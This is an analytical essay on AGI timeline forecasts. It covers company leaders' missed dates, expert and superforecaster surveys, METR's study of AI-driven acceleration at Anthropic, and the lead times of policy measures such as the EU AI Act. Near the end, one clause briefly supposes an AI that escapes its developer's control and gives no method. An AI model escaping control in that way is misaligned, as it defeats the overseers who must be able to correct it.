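We can find errors in the other direction only in forecasts that gave probabilities or said how far AI would get. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked how likely AI was to win Olympiad gold by 2025. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on mostly political questions, put the chance at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. The superforecasters expected gold around 2035 and the experts around 2030.

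In July 2025, a Google DeepMind model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42. The superforecasters had expected this to take about thirteen years, and it took three. Their estimate was too long by a factor of about four, which is a bigger error than Amodei made when he predicted progress on code too early.

In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest with prize money for accurate forecasts of AI test scores. The forecasters predicted that by June 2022 the best model would solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems. It solved 50.3%, which they hadn't expected until about 2025.

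Some insiders have also been too cautious. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, said that agents would need about a decade before they really worked, according to Fortune (2025). He meant agents that could do an employee's whole job, and the decade isn't up. But three months later he wrote that he had gone, within weeks, from writing most of his code by hand to having agents write about 80% of it.

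These cases are also hand-picked, since people remember the forecasts of events that happened sooner than predicted. But they show that forecasters with no product to sell can still make large errors.

### Overpromising before there were AI companies

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a program settled the Robbins conjecture, a respectable open problem in algebra, in 1996. Both achievements took about four times as long as predicted. Simon's 1965 claim that machines would do any work a man can do by 1985 still hasn't come true after three times as long as he allowed.

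Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent more than 50 billion yen over ten years on computers that were supposed to hold conversations, translate and reason like experts. The engineers built working machines, but ordinary computers soon caught up with them, and fluent conversation with a computer took another thirty years and a completely different method. The announcement still alarmed Britain and the United States enough that they funded programmes of their own, so an unrealistic date can lead governments to spend a lot of public money even when no company gains from it.

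Self-driving cars are closer to the present case, because companies made most of the promises. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, and there were none. Both predictions missed their deadlines, so a true-or-false count would treat them alike, even though Brin's came true three years late.

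For their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. The data didn't support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own death, in time to save them.

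Few of these people were selling AI, so people can keep predicting AGI a comfortable, fixed number of years away without a commercial motive. A later analysis of the same data by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, did find that people working specifically on AGI expected it substantially sooner than other AI researchers did, as would happen if people who expect AGI soon were more likely to choose to work on it.

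Today's version of the charge is that AGI is always a few years off, as Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* argued in early 2025. The charge fits Musk well, but not Demis Hassabis, who has since moved his date closer. It doesn't fit Amodei neatly either, since his date has, if anything, moved closer. In March 2025 he expected models as intelligent as Nobel laureates in two to four years, or 2027 to 2029, with 70 or 80% confidence. In January 2026 he was saying 2026 or 2027, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026).

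### Do company leaders err more?

The dates that company leaders missed were too early. People with no product to sell have erred in both directions, with Simon much too early and the superforecasters much too late. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates later and then earlier again. So company leaders seem to lean more consistently towards early dates. It is much less clear whether their errors are also larger, since Amodei was off by a factor of about three on code and the superforecasters by a factor of about four on mathematics.

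Outsiders may have tended to be too late, and company leaders too early, partly because they were predicting different things. The outsiders who were too late were mostly forecasting test scores. Amodei and Altman were forecasting what people would do with AI at work, which also depends on habits, budgets and managers. Hinton, who had much less at stake than either, made the same kind of mistake about hospitals. Altman's successful prediction, about new insights, concerned ability alone. Perhaps people tend to underrate how fast AI's abilities grow and overrate how fast they are adopted, and company leaders just talk more about adoption. Musk's prediction is the main exception, since it was about ability and was still too early.

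A firm comparison of AI company leaders' forecasts with outsiders' would need both groups to answer the same questions on the same day, with probabilities. Nobody seems to have run one. Redwood Research has asked Anthropic for forecasts three to twelve months ahead with clear criteria. It has also promised to praise company heads who make such forecasts, because public mockery of misses gives them a reason to stop forecasting. Newport reports that at least one company head has admitted an error: Altman, who said in 2026 that he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse.

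More deadlines fall in 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted in February 2026 that AI would perform at human level on "most if not all professional tasks" within twelve to eighteen months, so by August 2027 at the latest. Amodei's and Musk's deadlines are the end of that year. If all three are wrong, company heads' missed predictions will rise from three to six. The new misses will be weaker evidence than three independent misses, because all three predictions depend on the same technology and one unexpected obstacle could make them all wrong.

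## What outside forecasts and measurements say about how near AGI is

Forecasts from outside the AI companies vary widely. In spring 2026, a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. A few months earlier, users of public forecasting platforms put it at about 2030. The AI Futures Project now thinks that AI able to replace the best AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. These forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions and were made at different times. Much of the remaining difference comes from one investigation inside Anthropic, and the public can't see most of the evidence behind it.

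### Surveys of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round of 20 April to 11 May. For that round, AGI meant a system on sale to customers that could do two things:

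- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job;
- do so for no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

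People quote 2050 as the experts' date, but it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, the experts' figures imply a chance of about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is then in the late 2050s. (Multiplying one median answer by another is rough, but it won't be far off.)

The definition pushes the forecast date later. One occupation that AI can't yet do is enough to delay AGI, and a system that a company keeps for its own use doesn't count. Strictly, the institute also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and experts can take years to agree on something that has already happened. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an early report on the panel because of an error involving a question that was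 also framed as a prediction about other people's judgments.

Some evidence also suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of progress. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. More than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert expected over eight months had appeared within eighteen days.

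The same experts' median forecast for eight-hour tasks was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. That spring, in the AI Futures Project's first update of the year, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that models' time horizon was doubling every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in less than six months, passing eight hours in about November 2026.

An error about programming tasks in 2026 doesn't prove a similar error about every desk job in 2050. Still, the panelists seem slow to change their minds. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is an impact like electricity's. The superforecasters moved about twice as far. Most of them earned the title in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, according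 to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and they stayed accurate there for years. Their record on AI is worse, as their forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad showed.

### One group of researchers, two dates 69 years apart

In an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. They gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116.

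An occupation is made of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, and the 69-year gap between the two forecasts is hard to explain. Perhaps respondents thought of nurses and judges when they read "occupation" and of test questions when they read "task". *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a December 2025 post by the AI Futures Project, notes that forecasts in this survey also differed greatly depending on whether researchers had to name a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability.

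The forecasts also depended on when researchers were asked. When AI Impacts asked mostly identical questions fourteen months earlier, before ChatGPT came out, the dates were 2060 and 2164. The news in between moved the first forecast 13 years closer and the second 48. The group's latest survey, of 1,580 researchers in 2024, also predates the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

Forecasting platforms can update daily. At the end of 2025, an aggregate of two of them, Metaculus and Manifold, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, according to the same AI Futures post. Anyone can take part, and people who expect a lot from AI are presumably more likely to do so. A platform's median can also move because its participants have changed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows individual forecasters to try to avoid this problem.

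| Who answered | When | What had to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 2116 |
| Metaculus and Manifold users | By December 2025 | AGI, under the platforms' own definitions | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | A 90th-percentile professional in every desk job, at a limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
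| The institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

None of these people had seen the mathematical results of autumn 2026 or METR's report on Anthropic when they answered. They would probably give earlier dates now, but the spring panel's forecasts changed only slightly, which suggests that many people's dates wouldn't be much earlier.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

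Unlike surveys, which collect opinions, METR's study tried to measure how fast Anthropic's research is moving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They had scores for unreleased models but, according to Brinsa, neither asked for nor got the chance to try those models themselves.

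Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Accounts of this finding tend to omit "well-specified". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, which sounds like a finding about everything the systems can do.

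The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index. METR's central estimate is that the score rose 1.9 times as fast in the year since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing had changed. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

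Anthropic's fairly slow stretch before late 2025 is another reason for caution, because it makes the later rise look steeper. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos preview, also suggested that the model's leap came partly from its unusually large size and that the pace might fall back. METR's evidence counts against this, since METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and the newer unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

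METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life".

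### What a doubling would imply

Cotra argues that a doubling would be an enormous change in how fast researchers work, even though it sounds modest next to the claims of some company leaders.

1. A model's abilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before and abilities still improve twice as fast, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast.
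2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also use computing power. Suppose the two matter equally, so that progress depends on the square root of each. With no extra computing power, tripling progress takes 3², or nine, times as much work. Doubling it takes four times as much.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's guess is a factor of about ten.

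She means each researcher would do ten days' work in a day, a much bigger change than giving everyone nine assistants.

The second step is the weakest. It uses a standard economic formula that nobody has tested at speeds like these, and if experiments matter less than Cotra assumes, a much smaller speed-up in labour would be enough. Informed people also thought a factor of this size very unlikely only months earlier, as Redwood Research's title *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* suggests. So either METR's estimate is too high, the formula is wrong, or Anthropic's researchers have sped up far more than careful outsiders thought likely. The redactions make it hard to tell which.

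### The evidence readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and used it to redact most of the key evidence. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR listed the material it had seen but couldn't describe, including intermediate measures of training, estimates of progress in methods, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters a great deal for AGI timelines, but readers have the least information to judge it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

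The hidden evidence might not be decisive either, even if Congress subpoenaed it. METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together.

Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. Dropping the check hardly affects the speed estimate, but it shows that the company decided what outsiders could look at.

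### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It uses several methods to forecast when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI.

| Method | What it relies on | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments to run | The recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
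| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up people's work | Self-reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI handles at each level of automation | A graph from Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing productivity gain from each extra point of capability | Capability scores and, in one version, self-reports | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | The assumption that AI can keep improving AI without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
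| The group's full model, keeping only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate | METR's report | February 2027 |

The full model gives a later date if the simulated histories must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. Most of the simpler methods leave out the extra speed from automation itself, so the group regards them as conservative in that respect. The group also admits that self-reports may be too high.

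The agreement among so many methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on Anthropic's figures, METR's reading of those figures, or both. If that evidence overstates the pace of progress, most of the dates in the table are too early.

The group interprets METR's report to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, or roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. In August, even the most aggressive forecast from the group's own model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

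How much to believe a report of something you thought had a 4% chance depends on how often such reports are wrong. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 60% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't (invented figures). The chance that it is real then rises from 4% to (0.04 × 0.60) / (0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.10), or only 20%. If METR would report a speed-up that wasn't real just 2% of the time, the chance rises to 56%. So a forecaster who trusted the August model should have changed her mind a lot or a little depending on METR's error rate, which outsiders can't estimate well without the redacted evidence.

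Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that their model had been wrong, and they may well be right. The model was a few months old and had known weaknesses, and METR wasn't the only source that supported this conclusion. But they wrote quickly, said their modelling might contain errors, and named METR's report as the biggest influence on their forecast.

In August, Eli Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Less than three months later, he thought a harder milestone would likely arrive in 2027.

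During 2025 the group moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times. Early in 2026 it judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario, and in August 70–90% as fast. In November it estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasters who only wanted attention would have had little reason to publish later dates, as the group did in 2025. But a forecast that moves this much in response to one report could move back in response to another.

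Tom Davidson, whose model the group used, says in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that research would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A doubling without more computing power rules out the strictest theories in which experiments limit all progress, but a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. Someone could therefore accept 2027 for the automated researcher and still expect AGI much later.

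### Where measured gains fall short

The weakest evidence from companies is people's reports of their own productivity. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can rise more than value because people start doing things that AI makes quick. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, without having needed one.

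Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know the research on this, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

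In METR's early-2025 trial, AI slowed programmers by 19%, with a range of 2% to 39%, and they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points. That result was out of date by early 2026. In a February update, METR (2026) said programmers were probably faster with AI by then, but that it could no longer measure the effect well. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some programmers now ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to count. According to the AI Futures Project, the later data suggested that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might take it away.

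Counts of merged code don't settle how near AGI is. Anthropic called its engineers' eightfold rise in merged code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Tom's Hardware points out that the company's figures were unaudited and came out days after it filed to go public. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good as the old, an eightfold rise implies that each researcher's output has more than doubled. He said some of his colleagues disagree.

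All this weakens the forecasts that rely on self-reports. It weakens METR's estimate of a doubling much less, because that estimate is based largely on how well the models perform and would hold even if every Anthropic employee were wrong about their own speed.

Models do worse on tests of judgment. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, in which a model chooses the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error with 92 pairs is about ten points, so the model did barely better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

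Jaffe and Sherburn got almost the opposite result in October with *TasteVal*, in which Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight AI research tasks and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt among 24 experts. A model in *TasteVal* can run an experiment, see the result and choose again, whereas in *TASTE* it has to recognise a good idea before anyone has tried it. This looks like the same gap between checkable and open-ended work that Narayanan and his colleagues describe. It matters for the AI Futures forecast because one of the forecast's methods extrapolates AI's research taste in a straight line.

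Employment figures show little effect from AI so far. HRD America reported that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000. Goldman Sachs, cited by Fortune, counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, so the total for those three and a half years is smaller than a normal week's layoffs. Hardly anyone claims that AGI has already spread through the economy, and these figures are strong evidence that it hasn't. They are only weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2028, because an AI company can automate its own research long before its customers reorganise their work.

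### What is left without the companies' data

Outside forecasters vary widely in how independent they are of the companies. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR notes that it could lose access later if it criticises a company's redactions, but it still criticised them.

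The AI Futures Project, whose founder, Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, has no product to sell, but it relies on company data. In its first update of 2026, it also gave some weight to what researchers at AI companies said in public and in private. The group wants a pause in AI development, and forecasting an early date for AGI helps that cause.

These forecasters also know one another. Nikola Jurkovic, whom the visualisation lists among the AI Futures researchers, now works at METR. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt for comments on her essay. Kokotajlo says he lengthened one of his estimates partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. This is a normal way to do research, and critics inside such a circle can catch mistakes. But when four of its members agree on 2027, a planner has something closer to one well-discussed opinion than to four independent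 ones.

The survey organisations don't need confidential data, although the Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes people from industry. The institute, AI Impacts and Epoch AI also have an indirect financial link to the industry, because all three have received grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. There is little sign that this biased their results towards early dates, since two of the three produced some of the latest.

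Replacing the companies' data is one way to test how much they matter. In August, the AI Futures Project published a simple formula for when the Automated Coder will arrive. It takes the amount AI speeds up coding now, doubles the gain above 1 at regular intervals, and gives the date when the speed-up reaches 20. Kokotajlo assumed a speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the formula gives May 2028.

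His figure of 2 drew partly on Anthropic's staff surveys. If the true speed-up in August was 1.2, the top of the range from METR's later trial, the formula gives May 2029. With 1.04, the bottom of the range, it gives spring 2030. Because the growth is exponential, even a badly exaggerated starting point makes the forecast only a year or two too early. The doubling time matters more, and it also comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys. If it is ten months, the two dates become early 2032 and early 2034. These dates are for automated programming, which would come before AGI, and they assume that the growth continues.

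Public test results still suggest that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures since 2023 and finds strong evidence of faster progress in three. Its best explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, so most of METR's comparison period already includes them. A doubling at Anthropic would therefore come on top of at least part of that gain. METR also tests public models itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities have become harder to measure.

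A reader who used only such sources might give the expert panel and the forecasting platforms equal weight. The panel's answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The platforms gave a 50% chance by 2030, and a reasonable guess for 2039 is 75%. The average for 2039 is just under 48%, so her median would be about 2040. She should probably move it somewhat earlier, because the panel underestimated progress for 2026 and all these forecasts are months old, but she would have no good reason to move it to 2027.

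But leaving out the companies' data also biases her answer. Mowshowitz notes someone looking only at public models could argue there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. A sustained acceleration is visible only with the scores of unreleased models. If AI research speeds itself up, the evidence will appear first inside the companies, and a reader who waits for independent confirmation will learn of it late.

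## How much planning time overstated timelines would leave

Even if AGI announcements are publicity, governments don't necessarily have plenty of time, though people who see the announcements that way often conclude that they do. It depends on how much an announcement reveals about the date, how much weight other short forecasts deserve, how long preparations take, and how much harm starting them too early or too late would do.

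### What an announcement is worth as evidence

The planner in the earlier examples barely changed her estimate when a company head called AGI near. Suppose she now starts from a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and thinks there is a 95% chance he would call it near if it were, and an 80% chance if it weren't (all invented figures). The 80% is high because, as Belsunces Gonçalves argues, competition, fundraising and the need to look like the leader push companies towards such claims. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate is (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80), or about 23%.

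The announcement raised her estimate from 20% to 23%. If she later decides that he would have made it regardless of the truth, she should return to 20%. She has no reason to go lower, because the 20% came from other evidence.

She would have reason to lower her estimate only if companies were more likely to announce that AGI was close when it was far off than when it really was close. Even swapping the two figures would lower her estimate only from 20% to 17%. For it to fall to 5%, she would have to think he'd make the announcement 95% of the time when AGI was far off and only 20% of the time when it was close. Companies on the verge of AGI would then mostly keep quiet about it, which is hard to believe when they need investors.

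A statement against the speaker's interest would change her estimate more. With the original figures, her estimate would drop from 20% to 6% if he had the chance to say AGI was near and didn't.

### Mixing a near view with a far one

The planner has to base her 20% on outside forecasts, which disagree. Suppose a short-timeline forecast, something like the AI Futures Project's, gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and a long-timeline forecast, closer to the expert panel's in spring, gives 5%. Both figures are rounded and partly invented. If she gives the short-timeline forecast 30% weight and the other 70%, her own estimate should be 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 5, or 21.5%. If she gives the short-timeline forecast only 10% weight, her estimate falls to 10.5%, and more than half of that still comes from the short-timeline forecast.

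She would be wrong to average the dates instead. If she gives the same 30% trust to a median of 2028 and the other 70% to a median of 2050, the average is 2043. That seems comfortably far off, but there would still be a more than one in five chance that AGI arrives within about two years.

Toby Ord makes a similar argument in his 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*. He says that so many informed people disagree that nobody should hold a narrow range of dates, near or far. He notes that even Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known forecaster of short timelines, had a very broad forecast at the time. For AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates after 2050.

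Ord splits that forecast by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for all later terms combined. On these figures, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, and Ord wrote before the results of autumn 2026. But informed people still disagree, so Ord's reason for a broad range still holds. Ord gives Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work as 2045, and Erdil still put full automation as late as 2040 in a later debate with Kokotajlo.

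The planner should also revise her trust as the dates pass. The chance that 2028 ends without AGI is 40% under the near view and 95% under the far view. If that happens, her 30% trust in the near view should fall to (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95), or about 15%, but she will have used up two years of planning time by then.

### When starting now makes a difference

Suppose a safeguard takes four years to set up. If a planner starts at the end of 2026, it will be ready at the end of 2030. If she waits three years, it will be ready at the end of 2033. The earlier start makes a difference only if AGI arrives between those two dates, because otherwise the safeguard would be too late or in time on both schedules.

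The three forecasters in this table are invented.

| Forecaster | AGI by the end of 2030 (too late either way) | AGI in 2031–2033 (only an early start helps) | AGI after 2033 or never (in time either way) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Middle | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| Far | 5% | 4% | 91% |

Suppose the planner agrees with the near forecaster, then reads that the companies have been exaggerating and switches to the middle forecaster. The chance that an early start will make the difference rises from 8% to 25%, even though she may feel relieved. If she switches to the far forecaster instead, the chance falls to 4% and she can reasonably wait. Whether she should hurry or relax therefore depends on how much later AGI will arrive than the companies say.

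A four-year measure started now would be finished too late to help if AGI came in 2028, so the case for starting it now depends on the nearest announced dates being wrong. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) accept that many of the preparations they describe may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. They recommend starting immediately and prioritising whatever can be done quickly.

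In the table, a safeguard is either ready or useless, which is too strict. Legislators can sometimes finish a half-written law in a hurry. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy, as Arvind Narayanan expects, a labour-market measure that is ready two years after AGI may still help most of the people it was meant for. Both points widen the period in which starting early is useful, but they apply much less to safeguards against an AI that escapes its developer's control.

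### How long real measures take

The European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on AI, shows how long major legislation can take. The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | |
| Council and Parliament reach a deal | December 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
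| The law enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| The first prohibitions apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

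The last two dates reflect postponements the EU made in June 2026, when it delayed the duties for stand-alone systems by sixteen months from August 2026 and those for products by twelve months from August 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU did this because the technical standards were late and companies needed more guidance. The code of practice for general-purpose models was also ten weeks late when it came out in July 2025. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise the market, but about a year later only a few had notified the Commission of their contact points. Passing a law is therefore only part of the lead time. The AI Act took a little over three years to enter into force, and its high-risk duties need about as long again to take effect.

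The EU can also move fast. The amendment that postponed these duties took about nine months to become law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and that ban began to apply in December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the package. But the ban was about as easy to pass as a rule can be, because it was narrow, hardly anybody opposed it, and it was added to an existing law.

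An early start can also help with problems nobody foresaw. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which didn't exist yet. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and the rules began to apply less than three years after ChatGPT's release. They would probably have taken longer if the EU had needed to start a new law.

Building expertise can take longer than passing legislation. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't understand what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them, but in 2016 no ministry could have hired them at any salary.

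With these lead times, we can work out how much time the planner would gain if the companies were wrong. The table shows the latest date each kind of measure could start and still be ready.

| If AGI arrives at the end of | A one-year measure | A four-year measure | A law as slow as the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | End of 2028 | End of 2025 | May 2023 |
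| 2032 | End of 2031 | End of 2028 | May 2026 |
| 2035 | End of 2034 | End of 2031 | May 2029 |
| 2040 | End of 2039 | End of 2036 | May 2034 |

If company heads predict AGI in 2029 and it arrives three years later, a planner would have two years to start a four-year measure that would otherwise already be too late. A law on the AI Act's schedule would still be too late. If AGI arrives eleven years later than predicted, she would have more than seven years to spare even for the slowest law.

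These are the latest start dates for someone who knows when AGI will arrive, which nobody does. A planner whose median estimate for AGI is 2035 and who starts a four-year measure at the end of 2031 has a 50% chance of being late. To reduce that to 20%, she has to count back four years from the date by which she thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI, which may be years before 2035.

### What "long" timelines used to mean

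Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in her Substack *Rising Tide* in April 2025 that "long" timelines have become "crazy short". The essay's subtitle adds that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring".

Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought very advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years. They wanted to start safety research and build international agreement immediately, because this work could take years or decades. People with "long" timelines saw no evidence that such AI would arrive in the next thirty years, and thought preparing for it would be a waste of time. One 2016 post used 8,500 words to argue that there was more than a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

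Many people who now say that AI companies exaggerate still expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years. That forecast used to be considered alarming, and the argument that went with it still applies. If preparation takes a decade and AGI is fifteen years away, there are five years to spare. Anyone who argues that there is no need to start preparing has to defend a much later date than most of today's sceptics do.

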